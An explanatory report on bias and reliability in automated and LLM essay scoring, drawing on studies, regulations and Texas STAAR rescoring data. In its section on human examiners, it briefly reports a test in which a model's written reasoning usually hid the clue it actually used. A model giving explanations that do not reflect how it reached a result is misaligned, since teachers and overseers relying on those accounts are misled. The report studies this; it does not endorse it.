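Telling the model a student's first language while keeping the essay fixed would partly test whether the scorer reacts to who it thinks the student is. But the model may react differently to a label than when it infers the language itself. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group led to different average results, so a test that uses a label can't simply replace one that uses a name or a writing style.

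A more direct test would remove information about first language from an open model's internal calculations and check whether its errors shrink. Kwako and Ormerod found that a fine-tuned model's internal states weakly predicted students' demographics, but such information can be present without affecting the score. For now, distinctive writing is the simpler explanation, because experiments have already shown that rewording an answer can change its score even when the writer is the same. If that explanation is right, hiding names and labels won't remove the error.

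### Why the direction varies, and how leniency can do harm

Some of these experiments found a penalty and others found leniency. One explanation is that developers have trained models to avoid open prejudice, so an explicit mention of race or gender identity leads them to score cautiously or even generously. That training might not cover indirect cues such as income or musical taste. This explanation fits the ChatGPT 3.5 results and the higher scores for transgender and LGBQ+ students.

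Explicit labels don't reliably make models more careful. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared models' reactions to people described as dialect speakers with their reactions to text written in dialect. In a word-association task, 44 of 60 comparisons showed a significant difference, and naming the dialect usually produced the stronger bias. One possible reason is that developers have paid less attention to German dialects than to race.

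The experiments also measured different things, including marks, agreement and the wording of feedback. Popov's results show that the direction of the bias can change even when the model, task and pair of names stay the same. A school therefore can't correct for this kind of bias by adding a fixed number of marks for each group.

Leniency can harm the student whose score it raises, because marks help schools decide who needs support. For example, a school might offer extra writing lessons to students who score below 3 out of 6. If a student's work deserves 2.7 but gets 3.2 because the model scores more leniently when it sees a certain label for the student, that student misses the lessons. When places or prizes are limited, classmates whose scores weren't raised lose out too.

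Excessive praise can do similar damage. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially white ones, sometimes praise minority students more and criticize them less, partly because they fear seeming racist. The models may have learned this pattern from human writing. In FutureEd's *AI Essay Feedback Differs by Student Race and Gender, Study Finds*, Tanya Baker of the National Writing Project worries that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

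Tan and colleagues didn't measure whether students learned less from the altered feedback. But a student who is told only that their story is "powerful" gets less guidance on how to improve than one who is also told that the second paragraph needs evidence. If this happens on every assignment, the first student may fall behind, and later marks could reflect a real difference in skill that the feedback helped to create.

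## Is a machine's score less subjective than a person's?

Teachers can hold stereotypes about their students too, and they get tired, rush and disagree with one another. The case for machines is that software doesn't get tired and applies the same rules to everyone. No More Marking's *What do you prefer* adds that people make worse decisions when they have to decide more often or more quickly, and that schools struggle to recruit extra markers, whereas a developer can run more copies of a program without lowering its quality. No More Marking sells writing assessments that use AI judges, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

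### How often human markers agree

Software doesn't have to be perfect to improve on human marking. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, compares examiners' marks with a "definitive" mark that a senior examiner has agreed. In its *Marking consistency metrics* (2018), the chance of receiving the definitive grade for a whole qualification ranged from 96% in a mathematics qualification to 52% in an English language and literature qualification. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* gives figures for single papers, including just over 62% in history and more than 85% in physics.

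These figures make human marking look somewhat worse than it is. An examiner who gives 17 where the senior examiner gave 18 may have good reasons, and one mark can change the grade of a student near a boundary. Ofqual notes that the figures would be higher if they accepted more than one mark as legitimate.

Long answers are harder to mark than short ones, according to Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 between two trained markers on four sets of US school essays. In Gurin Schleifer and colleagues' biology study, the two experts marked short answers using narrow rules and reached a kappa of 0.89 to 0.98.

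People agree fairly well when they only have to choose the better of two pieces of creative writing. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reports that two people agree about 85% of the time, and that No More Marking's AI judges agree with people almost as often, 82% to 83% of the time. Both authors work for the company.

### Names, handwriting and dialect

Disagreement between markers is less worrying if it has nothing to do with who the student is. Morley and Walland (2025), in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, review British experiments that tested for this kind of bias, and most found none. In 1998, Baird varied male and female names and handwriting on A-level chemistry and English literature scripts and found no gender bias in the marks. The Scottish Examining Board in 1992, and Greatorex and Bell in 2002, also found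 no bias using English and history scripts that varied in the student's gender and ethnic origin.

Most of these experiments are more than 20 years old, and they concern exam marking, where boards train examiners and monitor their marks. A teacher who marks a familiar class alone has fewer safeguards. Morley and Walland work for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which runs exams, so they have an interest in the answer.

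Bad handwriting can affect a judgement even if it reveals nothing about the student's gender or race. In most of the large disagreements between human and AI judges that Christodoulou reviewed, the person had pressed the wrong button or misjudged a story because of its handwriting.

A student's dialect is harder to hide from a marker than their name. In the GPT-4 essay experiments that Siedahmed and colleagues summarise, both the model and human markers penalised African American Vernacular English, and the human markers did so slightly more.

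### How a model can inherit a prejudice

A model that learns from human marks can learn such a penalty along with everything else. Suppose each human mark *H* is the mark an answer deserves, *T*, minus a penalty *d* if the answer is in dialect, plus a random error:

$$H = T - d\,z + \text{random error}$$

Here *z* is 1 for an answer in dialect and 0 for any other. Fine-tuning typically rewards predictions with the smallest squared error, and the best such prediction is the average human mark for answers like this one:

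$$\text{machine mark} = T - d\,z$$

When a model is trained on human markers' scores, the markers' random errors average out, but a systematic penalty does not. If markers take off 0.3 points on average, the model learns to take off 0.3 points every time. More training data makes it learn the penalty more precisely. Checking the model against the same markers wouldn't reveal the penalty, because reproducing it improves the model's agreement with them.

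Suppose one marker in ten is prejudiced and takes a full mark off answers written in dialect, while the others take nothing off. The average penalty is 0.1 of a mark. With human markers, one in ten students who write in dialect would lose a full mark, whereas a model that learned the average would take 0.1 off all of them.

Morley and Walland give an example from hiring. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a tool for screening CVs after it favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed". The tool had learned from earlier successful applications, most of them from men.

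Prompted models can learn prejudice from general text even if they are never trained on a school's marks. Morley and Walland describe a 2024 experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which models chose adjectives for the writers of texts in Standard American or African American English. GPT-4 chose positive adjectives when the prompt stated that the writer was African American, but negative stereotypes when only the dialect suggested it. The experiment did not test marking, but it shows why removing names from scripts may not prevent bias.

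### Harsh and lenient models

"The same rule for everyone" also depends on which model applies the rule. Sunkavalli had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian practice essays for ENEM, a national exam marked from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 US school essays. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, setting out the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, but only the author's own records confirm the date.

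On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a gap of 219 points. Every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school that chose a model by correlation would not see this gap. The human scores came from practice websites that gave no details of their markers, so it is uncertain which models were too harsh, but this doesn't affect the gap between them.

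On the US essays, the models' average scores differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% for the two trained markers. A group of 11 models will usually have a wider range than a pair of markers, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the markers'. But if several people shared each marker's role, their differences in severity would have partly averaged out, and the comparison would understate how much individual people differ.

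Severity matters most at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite. If a model's scores differ from human scores by a consistent amount, a school can correct much of the difference using a sample of human-marked essays, but only if it knows the difference exists.

A model can also be harsh on one trait and not another. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested open models on 6,482 essays by English learners, which human markers had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. Llama 3.1 70B, the model that agreed best with the human scores, differed from them by these amounts when the prompt listed only the names of the traits:

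| Trait | Model's average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.12 |
| Syntax | −0.48 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 |
| Grammar | −1.04 |
| Conventions | −1.05 |

A whole point is a large loss when the human grammar scores had a standard deviation of only 0.69. The team suggests the model may have defaulted to an idealised native-speaker standard because the prompt didn't include the writers' age or language background. Human markers often adjust their expectations for learners. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the team tested no proprietary models.

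Newer models don't always differ much in severity. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 graded 40 transcripts of exams held as a chat with an AI system. They gave the same grade to 65% and were within one grade on 39 of the 40. Two of the researchers also graded ten transcripts. One was more lenient than both models, while the other was stricter and gave grades that overlapped with the models'. With so few transcripts, the comparison shows only that people can sometimes differ in severity as much as models do.

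### Crowding towards the middle

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant on 50 first-year bioscience essays from Cardiff University. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria. The models marked the essays on the same criteria under four conditions: with the rubric alone, with all the essays in one chat, with examples of human marks, and with examples of both marks and feedback.

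The human average was 66.1 out of 100, and the models' averages ranged from 3.6 points lower to 7.3 points higher. Differences for individual essays were much larger, from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it. The team's statistical model predicted that an essay with a human mark of 50 would gain about 16 points and one with 80 would lose about 13, so the two would get nearly the same score, about 66 and 67.

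Newer models also tend to mark the best essays too low and the weakest too high. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the full report on the 761 psychology essays, describes this pattern in the marks given by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers tried prompts that described the expected spread of marks and warned against bunching them together, but the problem remained even with the best prompts. A combined mark from the three models matched the human degree class for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

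Some narrowing is legitimate, because random errors spread human marks out. If human marks have a reliability of *r*, a scorer that gave every essay its true score would have a narrower spread:

$$\frac{\text{spread of true scores}}{\text{spread of human marks}} = \sqrt{r}$$

With a reliability of 0.6, the ratio is 0.77. In OpRaise's results, the ratio ranged from 0.47 for Gemini on the Cambridge essays to 0.82 for Claude on the Nottingham ones. Noise in the human marks could account for 0.82, but a ratio of 0.47 would require a reliability of 0.22, which is far too low to be plausible for moderated university marks.

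Regression to the mean also exaggerates the pattern at the extremes. Sunkavalli avoided this by sorting the US essays by one marker's score and comparing the models with the other marker. Crowding was clear on two of the four essay sets and absent on one. On the fourth, a set of long stories, the models spread the scores out more than the human marker did. A school would therefore have to check its own assignments to know whether crowding affects them.

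### Halo and order effects

A rubric with separate traits is meant to stop a strength in one trait from hiding a weakness in another. The halo effect undermines this when a good overall impression, or one strong trait, raises the marks for the others. Sunkavalli measured the effect by adjusting for each essay's overall quality, each trait's difficulty and each marker's severity, then checking whether the remaining differences in the trait marks were still correlated.

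On one set of US essays, the models' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human markers. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. This suggests models may separate traits at least as well as people. But an earlier comparison, which used different exams for models and people, suggested the opposite, and Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved. Requesting each trait's mark separately roughly halved the halo in six cheaper models, so part of the effect probably comes from producing all the marks together.

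The order in which two pieces of writing appear seems to affect machines' judgements more than people's. No More Marking had Claude 3.5 Sonnet make 398 comparisons between stories by ten-year-olds, then repeated them with the two stories swapped. The model changed its choice in 23% of cases and tended to favour the second story. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the company had set the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero. In the company's records of more than 37 million human decisions, people chose the left-hand script 51% of the time.

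The 23% and the 51% measure different things. Suppose a judge sees every pair in both orders. A pair with a consistent winner adds one left choice and one right choice, so only inconsistent pairs can move the total away from 50%:

$$\text{share of left choices} = 50\% + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{always left} - \text{always right})$$

If the company placed scripts at random, 51% implies a net lean towards the left-hand script in about 2% of pairs. The model's net lean could be as high as 23% if every changed decision favoured the second story. People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to position, and the 51% doesn't include those changes. The model was probably more sensitive to order than people are, but a full comparison would need people to judge the swapped pairs too.

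The order of the criteria can also affect a model's scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models score stories and summaries on several criteria at once and changed the order of the list. A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion. The texts weren't students' work, but many school rubrics use similar lists.

In the Cardiff study, GPT-5.1 Instant's marks averaged 3.6 points below the human marks with the rubric alone, but 7.3 points above them when it marked all the essays in one chat. That raised the average mark from about 62 to 73, or from an upper second to a first in the UK. Kay and colleagues didn't check whether marks rose steadily from one essay to the next.

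### Rubric wording and new versions

Two teachers can read the same rubric differently, and a model can respond differently to two rubrics that mean the same thing. Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics and compared the order of 11 models from harshest to most lenient. The measure was Kendall's τ, which counts how many of the 55 possible pairs of models keep their order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reverse order}}{55}$$

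The Portuguese paraphrase gave a τ of 0.89, meaning about 3 pairs of models switched order. The English one gave 0.56, or about 12 pairs. A school that chose the more lenient of two models could therefore find that it became the harsher one after the English rubric was reworded, even though the rules stayed the same.

A more detailed rubric doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Kucia and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a full description of each score instead of a short instruction, quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.60 for overall marks on US school essays. For the six traits in the English learners' essays, it fell from 0.32 to 0.24, and the average penalty for cohesion grew from 0.12 to 0.55 points. The team suggests that long descriptions of several traits may interfere with one another.

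Severity also changes when a company releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the Brazilian essays:

| Older and newer model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen scores fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if students wrote as well as before. Scores don't move in a consistent direction from version to version, so the table doesn't predict how later versions will score. A school can't always keep the old version either, as Sunkavalli found when he lost access to Sonnet 4 during the study.

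Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same while severity changed, which would have made the changes hard to notice. Someone monitoring QWK, the measure of agreement, might therefore notice that something had changed, but not whether the new version was harsher.

### Why repeatable scores can be unfair

When OpRaise's researchers had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Few human markers could match that. But the researchers had set the temperature to zero, and marks can vary much more without that setting. In an informal test reported in *Bias Bytes Special Edition*, Hedlund had GPT-5.4 mark one history script 100 times, and the marks ranged from 22 to 31 out of 52.

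Lowering a language model's temperature can make its scores more repeatable, but it doesn't correct an unfair penalty. A model that took two marks off every answer written in dialect could still give the same scores each time.

Averaging repeated scores has the same limitation. Sunkavalli divided the variation in the Brazilian scores into parts, which make it possible to estimate how far one model's score typically lies from the average score that models would give the same essay. If *k* is the number of repeats:

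$$\text{typical distance} = \sqrt{4048 + 245 + 3471 + \frac{1877}{k}}$$

The first number comes from differences in overall severity, the second from differences on particular topics, and the third from differences over particular essays. Averaging repeated scores reduces only the random variation between them, so the typical distance is 98 points with one score, 92 with three, and would still be 88 with an unlimited number.

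Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are fair either. In OpRaise's results, every pair of models had a QWK above 0.74, but the combined mark had a QWK of only 0.33 to 0.61 with human marks. Models that learned from similar text may share preferences, such as the one for long essays and varied vocabulary that the researchers found in all three. Even so, all three models agreed on the degree class for only 56% of essays. For many of the others, the class would depend on which model the university had chosen, so part of the subjectivity moves from the marker to whoever chooses the software.

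Using one model to score everything can also concentrate a bias. Suppose half of a school's markers add two marks for a blunt writing style and half take two off. A blunt writer whose eight assignments are split evenly between the two groups gains and loses the same number of marks. The same student would lose 16 marks if a single model scored all eight and took off two each time.

### Are human examiners more trustworthy?

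Morley and Walland argue that human examiners have more potential to be trustworthy because they can explain their marks. An examiner can annotate a script, link the mark to the rubric and answer a supervisor's questions. Training, monitoring and professional responsibility give the examiner reasons to answer honestly. Examiners in England also have an average of 20 years' teaching experience, according to Ofqual.

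A language model can also give a convincing reason for a mark, but the reason may not describe how the model reached it. Morley and Walland cite an Anthropic test that gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet clues to the answers. On one set of questions, the model's written reasoning mentioned using a clue only about 30% of the time. A teacher who read a model's explanation could therefore believe that a mark was based on content when it was actually based on spelling.

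Christodoulou and Wheadon raise the possibility that human markers are just as much of a "black box" as machines. Morley and Walland accept that nobody fully understands how the brain reaches a decision, but answer that people can still understand and question one another.

A better reply comes from Morley and Walland's own definition of implicit bias, which operates without a person realising it, so even an honest examiner can't report it. Sincerity makes an explanation a more trustworthy account of what the examiner believes, but it doesn't show that handwriting or dialect had no effect on the mark. Only a comparison of marks can show that, and such comparisons are much easier with software. A researcher can give a model thousands of reworded answers at low cost, while an examiner would tire, remember earlier versions and perhaps guess the purpose of the experiment. Morley and Walland acknowledge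 this advantage in cost and scale.

Test results are better evidence about hidden bias than an explanation from a person or a machine. This favours a tested model over an untested human marker, but not a model that a school adopts without testing. The results also no longer apply once the company changes the model or the school edits the rubric. Explanations matter more when a student disputes a particular mark. An examiner can reread the answer and defend or change the mark, while a model asked again may only give the same mark with another plausible reason.

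## What has happened where automated scores count?

Texas has an unusually full public record of schools disputing automated scores. In December 2023, the state began using an automated scorer for written answers on STAAR, its school tests. People still score about a quarter of the answers. The results help determine which students must take remedial classes and how schools are rated from A to F. If a school fails for several years, the state can replace its district's elected board.

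Requests for a person to rescore Texas reading tests have risen steeply. The figures come from *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) and *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Longview News-Journal, 2025). The 2025 count of raised scores is from July, when the state was still processing requests.

| Spring tests | Rescoring requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
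|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

### How the Texas engine works

According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas scorer measures features of the writing, such as grammar, spelling and sentence variety, along with features related to meaning. Its developer, Cambium Assessment, fits separate models to each question, using answers that people have already marked. Unlike chatbots, these models can only produce a score, so their record is weak evidence of how well GPT or Claude would mark the same tests.

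Texas officials often distinguish the state's scoring engine from a chatbot by stressing that the engine doesn't learn from one response to the next (The Texas Tribune, 2024). That is a weak distinction, because a chatbot doesn't normally retrain itself between answers either. The Texas models do change between batches. In spring 2024, Cambium refitted them with human marks from that year's tests and then rescored every answer.

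The engine scores each answer first and gives a zero, with no human check, to blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of eight words or fewer, essays copied mostly from the test, and longer answers written mainly in Spanish. These automatic zeros went to about 10% of all essays in spring 2024 and nearly 16% of third-graders' essays. However, people score all tests given in Spanish, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

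Human markers then score a random tenth of the remaining answers, plus any that look unusual or that the engine scored with low confidence. When a person scores an answer, that score is final. Of 9.7 million reading and writing answers in spring 2024, 28.2% got their final score from a person and 71.8% from the engine.

One of the checks for unusual answers protects students who write like the one in the puddle example. If too many of an answer's words are missing from the engine's training answers, an expert scores it. Experts gave zeros to between 97% and 100% of these answers, and the agency's study suggests that the state could stop sending them to people. But on one third-grade reading question, about 1% of 12,618 such answers earned a mark, which roughly 100 children would have lost if the zeros had been automatic.

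### What the raised scores can and can't show

Of the scores that rose in 2026, computers had originally given 58% and people 42%. This might suggest that the engine makes more mistakes, but it also scores far more answers. If the 2024 shares still held in 2026, an answer first scored by a person was more likely to end up with a higher score:

$$\frac{42/28.2}{58/71.8} = \frac{1.49}{0.81} \approx 1.8$$

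This doesn't show that people were the worse markers, because they get the borderline and unusual answers, on which any two markers are more likely to disagree. In the 2024 study, two people gave the same score to 84.8% of short answers in the random sample, but to 78.9% of those for which the engine's confidence was low. Districts also chose which tests to send, and they may have sent different proportions of machine-scored and human-scored work.

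The raised scores also don't show whether either kind of marker is too harsh on average. Texas doesn't lower scores on review, so a rescore can correct only marks that were too low. Even if a marker's errors balanced out, rescoring would produce thousands of increases and no decreases.

The 2024 study gives a rough idea of how many increases to expect from ordinary disagreement. In the random sample, the engine and the human markers gave the same score for an essay's ideas, on a scale from 0 to 6, about 54% of the time. Their averages were close, so about half of the other essays would have gained from a human score:

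$$0.46 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.23$$

That is near the share of requests that led to increases in 2025 and 2026. The comparison is loose, because a request can also concern short answers or essays that people marked the first time. Still, an increase in a quarter of cases shows how much chance affects a single essay score, whether a person or the engine gives it, and isn't evidence of a fault in the engine.

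The share of successful rescoring requests fell as their number tripled. This would happen if districts sent their strongest cases first and more doubtful ones later. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability told Menchaca that awareness of automated scoring and the review process had grown, which could explain the rise in requests even if scoring had not become worse. Rachel White of the University of Texas at Austin sees a trust problem, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). White thinks teachers who read their students' essays increasingly disagree with the scores.

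Third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain by ordinary disagreement. About 70% of the third-grade tests that districts across Texas submitted for rescoring received higher scores, compared with 28% for all grades together. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 third-grade tests rose, and nearly 40% gained at least four points on a ten-point scale. Districts chose which tests to submit in every grade, so selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Something probably went wrong with the original third-grade scoring, but the published figures don't show whether the engine, the human markers or the scoring rules caused it.

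The agency points out that few scores change. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) puts the figure at less than 0.5% of written answers on the reading tests, which more than 3.2 million students took. This isn't an error rate, because schools requested rescores for only about 2% of the tests and nobody knows how many scores on the other tests would have risen.

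A group of districts challenged the tests in court and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring could show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" His point about measurement is sound, but under the state's rules the human score always takes precedence in deciding the student's result.

### The rise in zeros

Complaints about the engine began with the number of answers scored zero. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, reports that roughly 8 in 10 written answers on the English II test got a zero in autumn 2023, the first session with automated scoring, compared with about a quarter in the spring, when people scored everything. The agency replied that many students who take the test in autumn have already failed it once.

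The agency also blamed a stricter rubric. It told NBC DFW that almost any attempt earned some credit under the old rubric, but an off-topic answer now gets a zero even if its grammar is perfect. Superintendents in Dallas and Fort Worth objected that their students had improved on other tests.

The spring 2024 study supports the agency on one point. On all eight essay questions, the engine's average score was within 0.15 points of the human average, on scales of 4 points for language and 6 for ideas. If the engine had wrongly given many zeros, its averages would have been much lower. However, the comparison leaves out the automatic zeros and covers a later session than the one that caused the alarm.

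### Results by student group

The same study compares the engine's scores with human markers' scores for several groups of students. It subtracts the engine's average from the human average, so the signs in this table are reversed to match the usual standardised mean difference (SMD). A negative number in the table means the engine scored the group lower than people did.

| Group | Essay ideas | Essay language | Two-point reading answers |
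|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Low-income students | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Black students | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Latino students | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| White students | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Girls | +0.04 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Boys | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

These differences are tiny, and the sample included about 66,000 essays by English learners. Every average in the table is within both the agency's limit of 0.15 for each group and the more common limit of 0.10. This is better evidence than most laboratory studies offer, because it comes from real tests and the human markers didn't see the engine's scores.

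Each figure in the table is an average over eight questions, so opposite errors could cancel out, and one reading question did miss a target for English learners and boys. The study gives no separate results for Asian American students or students with disabilities. The automatic zeros are missing here too, so if English learners write more very short essays or copy more from the passage, the table wouldn't show how the zeros affect them.

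The Texas Education Agency lists scoring-engine studies for spring 2023 and spring 2024 but no later ones, although Cambium refits the models to new answers. There also appears to be no public breakdown of rescoring requests or raised scores by student group. The 2024 results therefore can't show for certain what happened in third grade a year later.

### Who asks for a rescore, and who pays

A rescore costs $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. If the state charged for every unsuccessful request in 2026, the fees totaled about $2.6 million, or $190 for each score that rose. Parents can also request a rescore, but only through the district. Ben Jones, a high-school principal in Dallas, told The Dallas Morning News that low-income parents at the school were unlikely to risk $50.

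The Dallas school district takes that risk for families by requesting rescores itself. In 2025, it requested them for 59 students at Jones's school, and 22 scores rose, seven of them from a fail to a pass. Some of those students no longer had to take remedial English. In 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, 34% of the district's 5,100 requests succeeded, and officials estimated that automatic and requested rescores together helped five schools get a better rating.

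Other districts have had less success. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that Arlington submitted 4,370 rescoring requests in 2025, and The Dallas Express put the district's spending on rescores at more than $200,000. If both figures cover the same requests at $50 each, at least 4,000 scores stayed the same and no more than about 8% rose. The North East district reviewed its students' scores, decided that requests wouldn't help, and sent none.

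More than 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks took part in 2026. Nearly 90% of them had at least one score raised, but this is less damning than it sounds, because with a 21% chance of an increase per test, a district that sent in only ten tests would have a 91% chance of at least one increase.

No published analysis appears to compare requests from richer and poorer districts. Dallas shows that a district with many low-income students can use the system heavily, but small districts may have neither the staff to reread essays nor the money to gamble. Because scores can only rise, any difference in who asks becomes a difference in results. Suppose two districts have equally good essays, and one sends in 10% of its tests, of which a fifth gain two points:

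$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 2 = 0.04 \text{ points}$$

The district's average score barely changes, but 2% of its students get a higher score that equally good writers in the other district could not get.

Since December 2025, Texas has partly dealt with this problem by having people rescore every essay by a student who is one point short of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*). This rescoring is free and happens automatically, so it doesn't depend on a parent or district noticing a mistake, but a student who is two points short still needs someone to request it.

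The agency's main defence of the engine is that having people score every essay would take four to five times as many markers, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. Spread over 3.2 million students, the extra cost is about $5 to $6 each.

### Failures elsewhere: wording rules and malfunctions

In the clearest recent case of Texas students losing marks for their wording, the original rules for scoring very short typed answers, such as a single word or number, rejected some that deserved a mark. The agency's example was a student who types "ferst" when the answer is "first". The engine wasn't involved. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had gained credit after experts reviewed these answers.

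That is about twice as many students as gained from the 2026 rescoring requests. The rules had worked as written, but they were too narrow, which biased them against unexpected spellings. It isn't known whether this affected some groups more than others, though young or dyslexic students and English learners would be the obvious groups to check. Five districts and nine schools got better ratings as a result.

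In 2025, an automated scorer malfunctioned and gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays on Massachusetts's MCAS tests. The contractor, Cognia, attributed the errors to a temporary technical problem. Routine checks missed them, and they came to light after a teacher in Lowell read her students' essays and found that the scores made no sense. The state corrected the scores. No evidence has emerged that the errors affected any group of students more than others.

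### Teachers who use general chatbots

State tests leave a record that outsiders can examine, but a teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot usually doesn't. Anthropic's 2025 education report on how educators use Claude analysed about 74,000 conversations by people working in higher education, and about 7% involved assessing students' work. In nearly half of the grading conversations, the educator handed most of the work to Claude, although a small group of academics surveyed for the report rated grading as the task that AI did least well.

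The report covers one company's product. It doesn't show how many of these marks counted towards a grade, and it didn't test whether they were fair. An individual teacher can't tell whether the marks are fair either. In a class with five English learners, a comparison of the chatbot's marks with the teacher's own would typically have a margin of error of about 0.44 standard deviations, more than four times the usual limit for a group. Only a school or university that pooled marks from many classes could detect a bias of ordinary size.

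### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes software as high-risk if it evaluates learning outcomes. The resulting duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. A school that adapts a general chatbot for grading could take on the legal duties of a developer. The Act also bans software that infers students' emotions, but the Commission's guidance limits the ban to software that uses biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover a sentiment tool that analyses essays.

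In England, Ofqual said in 2024 that using AI as the only marker of a student's work does not comply with its rules. The rules apply to regulated qualifications such as GCSEs and A-levels, not to ordinary classwork.

In Texas, new tests will replace STAAR in 2027–28. According to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the law behind the change requires free rescoring for students who score one point below the next level, and districts can still request other rescores. The Texas entries below on bias testing and human review describe the agency's current practice.

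| | Bias testing | Human review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers must check their data for likely biases and reduce them, but the Act sets no numerical limit | Trained people must be able to oversee and override the system | A right to an explanation of decisions with significant effects, but no right to a human re-mark |
| Ofqual | Exam boards must avoid unjustified disadvantage to any group, with no set test for software | AI can't be the only marker | Schools can request a review of marking, then appeal |
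| Texas | The agency has compared machine and human scores by group, with a limit of 0.15 | People score at least 25% of answers | A person rescores on request, and automatically for essays one point below a level |

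## Which remedies reduce bias, and at what cost?

An appeal corrects a mark only after a student has received it. Designers can act earlier by changing an automated scorer's input, its model or how its scores are handled. The right change depends on the fault. A scorer that marks everyone too low needs a different remedy from one that marks English learners lower than other students for equally good answers, or one that misinterprets "get zippy".

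### Rubrics, reference answers and names

A rubric can mark content and language separately. For the puddle question, the scorer would decide whether the answer mentions heat and whether it mentions gas, and spelling would affect neither decision. A school that also wants a mark for writing can leave it out of the science grade.

Models handle simple decisions better than complicated ones. When Deng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 72B sort science answers into "correct" and "incorrect", the model matched the expert label 76% of the time. With five categories, it matched 57% of the time, and chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.51 to 0.34. These figures cover all answers together, so they don't show how much using fewer categories would improve the scoring of unusually worded answers.

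A clear rubric doesn't guarantee that a model will mark with the right severity either. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), researchers gave Anthropic's coding agent three structured rubric files for marking handwritten university exams. Its average mark still differed from the human average by 0.68 on a 20-mark exam.

Scorers that compare texts can use several reference answers. The scorer compares the student's answer *a* with each reference answer *r* and keeps the highest similarity:

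$$\text{similarity} = \max_k J(a, r_k)$$

The correct answer "Sunshine warms the puddle until its tiniest bits fly off as gas" had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.08 with the original reference. If a teacher adds the reference "The sun warms the puddle until the water turns to gas," the answer and the new reference share 5 of their 16 distinct words, so the answer's similarity rises to 0.31. But an extra reference can never lower an answer's similarity, so the wrong answer that inserted "never" into the original reference still scores 0.94.

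Adding reference answers gives credit to some correct answers that would otherwise be marked wrong, but it doesn't catch wrong answers that are marked correct. In the largest real example, about 27,200 students in Texas gained credit when experts accepted more versions of very short answers. Collecting correct answers with unusual wording takes time, and the best place to find them is students' past work.

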